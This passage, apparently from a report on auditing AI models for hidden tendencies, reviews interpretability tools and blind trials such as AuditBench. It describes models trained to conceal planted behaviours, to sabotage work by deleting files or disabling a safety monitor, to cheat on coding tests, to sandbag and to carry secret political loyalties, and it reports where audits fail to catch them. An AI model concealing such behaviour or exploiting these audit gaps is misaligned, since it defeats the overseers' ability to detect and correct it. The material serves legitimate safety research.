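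To build a trait direction, the auditor must first name the trait and produce examples of it. An auditor of the purchasing agent would have to suspect supplier A before starting. A high score can also be a false positive. An agent that reads a customer's complaint about a fawning salesman could score high without flattering anyone, because text about flattery may resemble flattering text.

### Sparse autoencoders

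A *sparse autoencoder* looks for many patterns at once, without anyone naming them first. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. An *encoder* turns an activation h into a much longer list of strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A *decoder* multiplies each strength by its own direction and adds the results to give an approximation ĥ:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

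Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part measures the error in the approximation. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions together reproduce it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third reproduces it alone with strength 5, which gives a lower penalty. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the few largest strengths.

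A *feature* is one of these directions together with its strength in a given activation. Researchers use far more features than an activation has numbers because they suspect that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this *superposition hypothesis*, under which concepts overlap and each number contributes to many of them. Training doesn't name the features, so people or other models label them afterwards, using the texts in which they are strong or the words they make more likely.

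### Looking for altruism in Llama

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B in a dictator game with $100 to divide. With neutral instructions, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier experiments. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt described it as a selfish one.

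Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted those for selfish prompts from those for generous ones, as for a trait direction. They then measured how closely each feature's direction matched that difference. To rule out quirks of wording, they repeated this with eight variations, such as a different sum or "egoistic" in place of "selfish". They kept only features that ranked high and pointed the same way every time. This left 2,048 candidates out of about 8.4 million features across all layers, with the most around layer 20.

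Zhang and colleagues then sorted the candidates by the kinds of task in which each was active. Of these, 327 were relatively more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 328 in multi-step problems, such as school arithmetic. They call the groups System 1 and System 2, after psychology's distinction between fast and deliberate thinking, but do not claim that the model thinks in either way.

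To test whether the features affected giving, they used *activation patching*. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the multi-step features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, about 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-judgement features reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing the same number of randomly chosen, unclassified candidate features reduced it by 0.6 points. Doing the reverse under the selfish prompt raised giving in a similar pattern.

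The features' labels are less certain than these effects. Zhang and colleagues compared the ten words each feature promoted most with lists of keywords, and one match was enough to assign a label. The "fairness" list includes "half", "middle" and "50", and the "self-interested" list includes "zero", "0" and "all". In a game where the fair answer is 50 and the selfish one is 0, some of these features may make those answers more likely without representing anything about the other player.

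Other games provide a partial check. Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a steering direction and added it while the model played with neutral instructions. In a trust game, where the model sends money that triples in value and may get some back, it sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Steering shifted its contributions to a common pool in the same directions. It made almost no difference to the model's answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it does not change every number the model gives. However, the puzzles have correct answers, and the steering may be too weak to change an answer the model already strongly favours.

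One result suggests that "generosity" may be the wrong name for this direction. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Steering towards generosity raised the lowest offer the model would accept, whereas a more generous responder might accept less. A preference for equal splits or a push towards larger numbers in games about money would explain this better. An auditor could test the second explanation by asking the model how much it would keep instead of how much it would give. Steering towards generosity should lower that amount unless it is only pushing the model towards larger numbers.

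Zhang and colleagues also avoided much of the sampling usually needed to detect a small preference. They read the model's probabilities for the ten most likely next tokens and averaged the valid amounts, instead of running the game thousands of times. Similarly, if the purchasing agent had to answer with a single letter, an auditor could read a 52% probability of A from one run instead of counting choices across 4,900 orders. The auditor would still need many different requests to see whether the preference holds across parts. If the agent reasons before it orders, most of the sampling would also be needed again, because the written reasoning usually settles the choice before the agent answers, and it could settle on either option in a given run.

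The autoencoder could be trained without specifying altruism, but Zhang and colleagues had to know they were looking for it, because they found the features by contrasting two prompts. They also needed full access to the model and an autoencoder trained for it. Both are available for several open models, but a company that rents a closed model could not repeat this study on it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

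When a tendency comes from fine-tuning, the auditor may be able to find it without naming it first, by comparing activations before and after. Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

and averaged it over the passages. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference reflects something the model now carries into unrelated text.

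They read this difference in two main ways. With *Patchscope*, they inserted the difference into a prompt in which the model repeats words, and recorded which words came out. They also added the difference to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. When they did this with a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

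Minder and colleagues tested 33 models whose fine-tuning was known, including some taught false facts, some taught bad advice and some that kept a word secret. About 20 to 80% of the top words from Patchscope related to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. An investigator agent given these results identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent without them.

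One of the models had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments, and the comparison produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This could be a useful check for a company that trains on another model's output and can't detect such a preference by reading the data.

The method needs the weights of both versions, but not the training data. The earlier version does not have to be the immediate predecessor. In a test with five false facts and two model types, the investigator did about as well using the raw model, before any training as an assistant, as the earlier version. But if the purchasing agent's lean comes from how often A's name appeared in the original training text, there may be no earlier version without the lean.

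A real trace can also mislead. A model fine-tuned on even-handed purchasing records would probably produce words such as "order" and "supplier", and possibly the names of the largest suppliers. These words would show what the records were about, not whether the agent favours anyone. An auditor who saw supplier A's name should treat it as a reason to run a paired test.

Two versions of a model can also be compared from their outputs alone, and simple methods do this well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on replies from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes the differences between each pair of replies, and the pipeline groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads the replies, and the pipeline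 looks for features that are active more often for one model. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the first described behaviour in more useful terms. For example, it reported that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

This result is weaker evidence against white-box methods than the paper's title may suggest. Both methods read only outputs, and Kempf and colleagues did not test the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used. The study by Kempf and colleagues shows that a sparse autoencoder adds little when it is used only to read replies.

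A model's outputs may not reveal an assumption it has learned. One model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and both methods missed this. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the replies they had collected put the assumption into words. They think access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed it.

### Asking a second model to read the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. Each question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations at those positions, scaled to a suitable size. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering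 questions about the other model's system prompt, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations it received. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracle to fine-tuned versions of the same model that it had not been trained on. On models hiding a secret word, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also beat earlier white-box methods on models with a hidden assumption about the user's gender, which is the kind of assumption Kempf and colleagues missed. However, Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle about gender, whereas Kempf and colleagues gave their methods no hint of what to look for. An oracle can also take open questions, but specific ones are easier to answer and check.

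An oracle's answers are not reliable enough to use alone. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles were often too vague to be proved wrong and tended to invent details when pressed. It also describes an error called *text inversion*. Activations contain much information about the nearby text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader could. If it reports that the purchasing agent is "thinking about supplier A", it may only have recovered A's name from the quote. To check for this, the auditor should put the same question to an ordinary model that sees the text. If that model answers equally well, the activations have added no information beyond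 the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced some of these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, mainly by training an oracle on questions that are hard to answer from the surrounding text. Their oracle still frequently made things up. They also found that some poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. On a test for flattery, an earlier oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But when a random flattering case was compared with a random clean one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability on the flattering case 83% of the time. An auditor who reads only the oracle's answers would miss the useful signal in its probabilities.

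Asking repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An auditor using this threshold would have no answer for the other cases.

### Descriptions without a question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations without needing a question about them. Its *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A *verbaliser* turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards text that lets the reconstructor closely recover the original activation. For three Claude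 models, the activations reconstructed from the text accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation between the originals.

The method can suggest causes nobody had thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. Anthropic then looked for training examples that could have caused this and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

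The training does not require the descriptions to be true. A description produced from a passage about Korean history may name a chronicle the passage never mentions, because a related detail still helps the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more reliable than those appearing once. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has a record of what a model "believes" to compare the other claims against.

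The evidence conflicts on whether more training makes invented details more common in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a fairly constant rate of false claims, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accurate claims in a short final phase of training. When they used that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

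Bazzani and Mossing also showed that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model does not report itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, using 32 different wordings of the request. With almost every wording, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This matters when an agent's tendency depends on the user, because the agent's activations may reflect a user's background that its output never mentions. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage may be smaller for leading models.

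Outside auditors can use the method on the open models for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions. For a closed model, they depend on its developer for access. Even with access, describing every token of a long purchasing session takes too much computation. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the computation. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made a fabricated passage easier to spot but a secret word harder to find, because the evidence for the word was concentrated in a few tokens.

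### From a represented concept to a motive

A model can represent a concept without acting on it. The purchasing agent has to represent supplier A to read A's quote, even if it never orders from A. In the altruism study, some of the features that reliably distinguished generous from selfish prompts made emotional words such as "hate" or "sad" more likely, but patching those features hardly changed how much the model gave. An auditor who looked only at the correlation could have concluded that emotions such as guilt make Llama generous.

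When a concept appears in a model's activations can matter too. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to report the result of a calculation from a tool rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which sounds like a motive, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this, since the answer depended mostly on a result the model had worked out before it called the tool.

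Causal tests are the best reply to this objection, and some come close to identifying a motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took descriptions of its activation just after that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations at that single token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than adding a random direction. Since the edit was about the reward, not which number to say, it seems to have changed part of the reason for the answer.

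These tests can still fail or mislead. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same technique to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked only about half the time. Steering also shows only that a direction can change behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it. Patching is somewhat more convincing because it uses values the model itself produced under another prompt.

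A motive also implies something about what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and internal activity has so far been less informative about this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a misleading mark beside a wrong option. When it answered wrongly, they tested whether removing the mark changed the answer, and whether a description of the activations could predict this. Neither their improvements nor training past an early stage made the predictions more accurate. They also cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation methods predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone. To find out whether A's name caused an order, the auditor would do better to change the name and run the order again.

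**Tendencies with no single direction.** A tendency may also be spread over several patterns. In the two-number example, suppose praising the user's work shifts activations by (3, 0), while agreeing with the user's mistakes shifts them by (0, 4). The average shift is (1.5, 2), in the same direction as before, (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves 80% of the length of the first shift and 60% of the second. The auditor might remove the "flattery direction", see only a modest change, and wrongly conclude that the model isn't very flattering. Opposite tendencies can even cancel, so if an agent favours A for bearings and B for gaskets, the average difference could be close to zero.

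In the altruism study, one combined direction changed behaviour in several games, which is somewhat reassuring. But that direction came from 655 features at different layers, and generosity in money games is a much narrower tendency than influence on people. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage came largely from how many claims it could make and how quickly. There may be directions for long or one-sided replies, but the reader's change of mind is not in the model's activations.

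Planted tendencies may also be more visible than natural ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that their traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by adding a little "cake" to everything. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference with its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary web text got better in two. The trace therefore affects what the model does, but mostly because the training was so narrow.

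Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces sharply, even when it made up only one part in eleven. When half the data was ordinary text, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general topic. In some cases, especially with one Llama model, the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the models had learned less. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no readable trace. This is a problem for auditors, because a commercial agent's tendencies are likely to come from broad training.

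To address this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary conversation for up to 90% of the fine-tuning data in their tests. Their oracle still recovered some of the secrets, so the traces do not depend entirely on narrow data. But the researchers describe their benchmarks as simplified, because each model had changed in only one or a few ways.

The purchasing agent's lean would be harder to find than any of these planted tendencies. Choosing A 52% of the time instead of 50% takes only a slight change in probabilities, which could come from many small associations with A's name. An auditor with full access could still compute a direction in the model's internal activity from runs in which the prompt tells the agent to favour A, then remove that direction during ordinary toss-up orders. If A's share fell to 50%, and removing random directions of the same size left it at 52%, the auditor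 could conclude that the direction contributes to the lean. If A's share stayed at 52% without the direction, the auditor would know only that the lean does not depend on it.

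## How often auditors find planted tendencies in blind trials

To learn how often an audit works, researchers need models whose tendencies they already know. In a *blind trial*, one group trains a tendency into a model. A second group, which doesn't know what the tendency is, investigates the model and reports what it suspects. The first group then checks the report against the tendency it planted. If some models have no planted tendency, the trial also measures false alarms.

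### Four human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early blind trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing supposed flaws in the models that developers use to predict people's ratings, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

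Three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective. These three had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies. The training data probably helped a great deal, because it contained documents that plainly described the flaws. But the trial cannot show whether the data or the weights mattered more, because no team had only one of them. It also covered only one model, and a team that knows the answer cannot take part again.

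### How AuditBench hides a tendency

Replacing the human teams with an AI investigator makes it possible to repeat a trial many times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. According to the team's March 2026 announcement, models trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%.

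To make the models harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues told a version of Claude to act as if it had the behaviour, used adversarial prompts to get it to admit to it, and had another model rewrite the admissions to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers, using *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They trained the other half with KTO, which also trains a model away from the original admissions and was more effective at preventing them. With two ways of planting each of the 14 behaviours and two ways of training against admissions, there were 56 models in total.

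The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Its instructions state that the target has a planted behaviour but don't identify it. It can write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most settings it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it condenses its findings into at most ten guesses, and another model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set. They later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so the newest results differ slightly from the March results.

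### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Some tools raised this figure considerably, and others lowered it:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model writing varied prompts | 58.0 |
| Invented user turns, with an auxiliary model writing varied prompts | 53.2 |
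| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model writing varied prompts | 51.6 |
| Any one of these three techniques without the auxiliary model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but much more often on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. On the document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The method probably works better on document-trained models because completing a document resembles the training that planted their behaviour.

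How a model was trained mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest models (documents and SFT) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO). On the hardest models, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of model most resembles a commercial agent with an unplanned tendency, so there is no good reason to quote the highest figure rather than the lowest.

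White-box tools performed worse than the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the *logit lens*, which translates activations at a middle layer into the words they make most likely. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with SFT, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with SFT. On the KTO models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points (documents) and 3.8 points (conversations).

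The result for KTO is surprising because that training penalised written admissions and did not directly target the model's internal activity. Perhaps the investigator still has to confirm an internal clue by questioning the target, and KTO made the target's answers less revealing. The training may also have changed the internal activity.

These results count against the white-box tools tested more than against white-box access in general. The autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, which would seldom trigger a behaviour that needs a special situation. None of the 13 sets of tools included a comparison with an earlier version of the model, a method that worked well for Minder and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately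 underperforming.

### Why useful evidence often did not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without an investigator. Some tools produced good evidence of the planted behaviour but did not help the investigator find it. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the start of the target's response, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. An auxiliary model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once removes this problem, which explains much of the difference between 35% and 58%.

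A tool can also distract the investigator from a better approach. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Investigators that read the Petri summaries tested the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, they tested suspicions taken from the summaries, for example that the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

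Investigators could draw the wrong conclusion even when they had the right evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about coding.

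Such mistakes depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Anthropic released it in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A current leading model might do much better with the same tools, particularly at recognising what the evidence means, but it would help less with behaviour that the tools never brought out.

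### Which social tendencies are easy to find

Seven of the planted behaviours are social tendencies of the kind that could affect a user or a counterpart. How easily the investigator found them depended largely on how often they appeared:

| Planted tendency | When it appears | How often the investigator found it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Nearly every reply | Reliably with ordinary chat |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Nearly every reply | Reliably with ordinary chat |
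| Self-promotion | Nearly every reply | Reliably with ordinary chat |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | When a user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, 41 of 64 with Petri summaries |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | When the conversation turns to particular laws | 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 of 16 with activation oracles (documents and SFT) |
| Praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers | When users say they work there | Rarely with ordinary chat, 29 of 32 with varied user turns (SFT) |
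| Loyalty to Russia's interests | In discussions of policy | Often missed with ordinary chat |

**Flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion** show up in almost any conversation with these models, so the investigator can notice the pattern without asking a special question, then confirm it with a few more questions. Training a model not to admit to flattery does little to hide it, because the flattery still appears in its replies.

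**Deference** is harder to find because the user has to be wrong about something, and it may take several turns to appear. Petri's longer conversations gave it more chances to appear, which probably explains why Petri's summaries more than doubled the success rate. But auditors identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and only 37 with the summaries. An auditor might therefore do better to run both kinds of investigation separately and combine the findings.

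**Praise reserved for one group** stays hidden unless the investigator happens to claim to belong to it. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation helped. It produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training conversations had included such people. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. The same method might expose an agent that gives better advice to supporters of one party, but it would work less well if the agent's training had not included users who stated their politics.

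**Secret loyalty and scepticism about regulation** show only when the conversation reaches the right subject. Even then, the investigator has to recognise bias in an answer that could pass for a reasonable opinion. For scepticism about regulation, many tools could point the investigator to the subject. Sparse autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, while prefilling and text completion with varied prompts both raised it to 15 in 16. The loyalty in AuditBench can appear in many policy discussions. A loyalty that needs a rarer situation could be much harder to find.

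### A trial that included clean models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted tendency. A smaller Anthropic trial, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), also included two benign models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, but did not train them to evade an audit. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. One researcher, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to examine the results.

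The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. But with so few models, it remains very uncertain how often he would miss a saboteur or wrongly flag a benign model. An auditor who detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one who wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

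The automated part of the audit identified only one saboteur. For the other two, Petri's judge had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the overall report and the average scores did not reflect it. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 20 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.08 points, which ordinary variation can easily conceal. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

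The benign models made the auditor's task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. An audit's result therefore depends partly on how much the benign models misbehave in ways unrelated to the planted tendency.

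All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. If an agent's only sabotage were slightly worse work for one client, an auditor would have to compare its average performance across clients, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do effectively.

### Loyalties and other tendencies that need a trigger

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a much narrower loyalty than the one in AuditBench. They trained three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. In test conversations with such users about that politician, the models did so about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations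 about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and invented user turns, while giving the auditor more and more information. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of information. The detection rate was zero when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, and still zero when the auditor also knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician but not the trigger, the highest detection rate was 17%, from asking the middle-sized model direct questions. With only 30 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, by the rule of three.

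Petri did no better until it was given both the politician's identity and the trigger. With both, people who read 20 conversations with the smallest trained model found loyal behaviour in 40% of them, but they found it in 70% of the conversations with the same model before the loyalty training. Without that comparison, an auditor could have counted the 40% as a successful detection.

An auditor without this information could test many politicians and triggers in turn, but with 50 politicians, 20 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 20,000 conversations. Checking the training data takes less work for a developer who has it. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training examples. When one example in eight was harmful, seven examples got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, three got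 the highest rating, and only one of those was harmful. They warn that data designed to look innocent could defeat this check.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar negative result for ordinary black-box attacks in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One endorsed users' faulty reasoning, and another left out obvious dangers. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of attack, with 100 answers from each model, brought out the misbehaviour about equally often in the trained models and the controls.

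Kane and colleagues could tell models with a hidden behaviour from their controls by training both a little further. They gave each model blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, and let the training change only a small random share of the weights. A model that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it without the trigger much faster than its control did. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3 to 10% of the weights could change. Neither model learned anything when too few weights could change, and both learned when all of them could.

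This method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, though they need not match it exactly, and the auditor does not need to know the trigger. For the AuditBench model that expresses scepticism about AI laws, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models they tried from the original Qwen model, but they had selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly. They have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and these were not blind trials.

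An auditor might adapt this method to the purchasing agent by training one copy on orders that always go to A and another on orders that always go to B. If the copy trained on A learned faster, that would be some evidence that the agent already favored A. Nobody has shown that the method can detect a difference as small as two points.

### What a success rate means

Allowing ten guesses per run makes success easier. If every run produced ten different guesses, a success rate of 58.0% would mean that about 5.8% of all guesses were right, and 35.5% would mean about 3.6%. A company would then have to test each guess. If it tested all ten at the 5% significance level and none was true, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

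Some guesses might also succeed without much investigation, so the 35.5% should be compared with what an investigator could achieve by guessing, not with zero. A fixed list that included flattery, deference, self-promotion and emotional attachment would be right for 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29%, if the judge accepted the wording. The investigator evidently did not rely on such a list, since with ordinary chat it named deference in only 17 of the 64 runs where that was the answer.

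Pooling runs increases the chance of finding a rare behaviour but also produces more wrong guesses. If a single run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the behaviour, then 16 independent runs have a 64% chance of finding it at least once. They also produce up to 160 guesses, and an auditor of a real model would not know which of them to believe.

The largest gap in AuditBench is that it doesn't measure false alarms. The investigator knows that there is a planted behaviour, and its instructions encourage it to finish with close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. It would probably produce a similar list for an ordinary Llama model. Running it on unmodified models, and telling it that some targets are clean, would show how reliable its guesses are. The scoring can also be too harsh, because the judge would count a guess as wrong even if it described a real fault that Llama had before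 anyone planted anything.

It is hard to say whether unplanned tendencies are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Planted tendencies are easier to find in some ways, because the training is narrow, each model has one strong behaviour, and half of the AuditBench models learned from documents that describe it. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models not to admit to the behaviour. A company whose assistant learned to flatter through ordinary training on approval would have had no reason to do that.

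An accident during the making of AuditBench provides a little evidence that a general search can find an unplanned tendency, at least when it is common and looks obviously wrong. In the faulty KTO data, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Some of the resulting models finished their answers and then wrote the user's next message too. Sheshadri and colleagues had another model search 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, and it flagged this habit. A more specific check found it in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled.

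Kane and colleagues tested their method on two tendencies that nobody had deliberately planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the Qwen model reached 64% of the level of false claims that full training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was 0%. The method therefore works on at least some unplanned tendencies, but other researchers had already discovered both of the ones tested.

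None of these trials tested a tendency as slight as the purchasing agent's, which is to choose supplier A in 52% of toss-up orders. An investigator can recognise the AuditBench behaviours in a conversation once the right situation arises, but can't recognise this preference that way. Even an investigator that guessed "favours supplier A" would need about 4,900 toss-up orders to check that guess, or 49 uses of a tool that returns 100 replies at a time.

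## Whether an audit holds for the agent people actually use

Blind trials test auditors on a model that doesn't change during the audit. A company that buys an agent gets a model combined with other software, and several parties can change either one after an audit. An auditor might run thousands of test purchases in which the suppliers are equally good and find that the model has no preference for any supplier, while a purchasing agent built on that model favours supplier A.

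### Where an audit result can stop applying

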